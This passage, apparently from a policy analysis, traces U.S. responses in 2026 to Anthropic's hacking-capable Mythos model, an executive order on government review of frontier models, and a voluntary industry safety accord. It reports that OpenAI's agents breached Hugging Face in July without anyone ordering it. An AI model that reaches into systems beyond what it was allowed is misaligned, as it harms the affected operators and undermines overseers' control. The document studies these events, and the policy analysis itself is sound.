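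Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily called in the heads of financial firms to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The same month, Vice President JD Vance, worried by a White House briefing, called Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Microsoft. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gokmen (2026), he warned them that such models could enable cyberattacks that local governments were unprepared for, and told them, "We all need to work together on this."

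Shortly before the announcement, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. The administration still took Anthropic's warning seriously, even though CISA, the federal agency that protects civilian networks, had not been able to try the model when GZERO Media wrote about it in April. The banks and software companies that had seen the flaws probably helped persuade officials, since they had no part in the dispute.

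The administration then drafted an executive order. An early draft would have required government review of new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day, saying that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to weaken the United States against China. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had taken his objections directly to Trump. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) mentions resistance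 from several technology executives.

Trump signed the order on 2 June with the review cut to 30 days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that had leaked on 22 May, so the shorter review seems to be most of what the objectors won at that stage. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the final terms:

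- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability.
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.
- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse, in which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
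- Nothing in the section on new models authorises the government to require a licence or permit for one.

iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already been submitting models to a testing centre in the Commerce Department for a few years before the executive order. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", according to TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House*.

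Mythos surprised specialists much less than it surprised officials. Ball calls the model "right about on trend" for its size and computing power, and says people had forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had covered the issue. Ball has an interest in this account because he helped to write the plan, but Business Standard also reports that Mythos sped up policy work that was already under way. The forecasts had put the issue into a plan, and an order followed eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Public opinion added to the pressure, as polls showed that voters feared for their jobs and blamed data centres for their energy bills.

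The agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold and design the voluntary framework. Because the test is classified, outsiders have little way of knowing which models have crossed the threshold. Any binding regulation would have to come from Congress, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In November, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* reported on an analysis that found Washington still relied on the companies' own assurances about their systems.

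### After the breach of Hugging Face

Unlike Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was unplanned, which made it closer to the industrial accidents that Birkland studied. Officials still depended on Hugging Face to disclose the attack and on OpenAI to admit that its agents were responsible. They also depended on OpenAI to let in the investigators who explained what the agents had done.

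In September Senator Josh Hawley, who had wanted to cut ties with Chinese AI after DeepSeek, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Axios reported. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach can't have been its only cause.

In September, Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to pace its progress, and Altman of OpenAI agreed. Two weeks later Trump refused to slow development. On 29 September he and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the event, Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according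 to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The accord is one page long and creates no enforceable duties, though Trump called it morally binding. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that the naming order imposes nothing on private companies. The lawyers think the voluntary accord could matter more in time, because such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

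CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines officials set when they met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controlling its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and a board committee "will aim to" have met to review compliance. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind is roughly what went wrong in July. It is too early to say whether the companies will meet the deadlines the White House announced.

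### How much the abilities did without advocates

These events seem to have changed the timing of policy more than its content. Specialists had argued for years that AI would learn to hack, yet the administration still published a framework that mostly left companies alone. Once a model could actually hack, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met with the banks within three days, which advocates' forecasts had never led them to do.

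The order's contents depended much more on who had influence than on test results. In May, independent testers confirmed that Mythos was as strong as Anthropic had implied, yet over roughly the same weeks the government's review period fell from 90 days to 30. Better evidence should have favored a longer review. The people who wanted a shorter one had access to the president, and their argument about China did not depend on whether the model worked.

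Stronger evidence of danger didn't lead to stronger measures in the autumn either. Mythos showed that a model might help somebody attack a company, while the Hugging Face breach was a real attack that nobody had ordered. Both led to voluntary measures that the companies accepted. The breach may have had more effect than this suggests, since Congress and the Federal Trade Commission work slowly and had not finished their inquiries.

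Of these cases, AlphaGo comes closest to a human-blind AI, because it knew nothing about people beyond how they play Go. Its developers chose a game that Koreans and Chinese care about and an opponent whom Koreans admired. Governments responded with money, which is easy because no industry has to give anything up. A human-blind AI could also find software flaws, as Mythos did, but it couldn't have decided whom to tell. If Anthropic had published the flaws, criminals could have used them, and if it had kept them to itself, the banks would have had no reason to worry. Anthropic instead showed them to a few large companies, so officials had someone other than Anthropic to ask.
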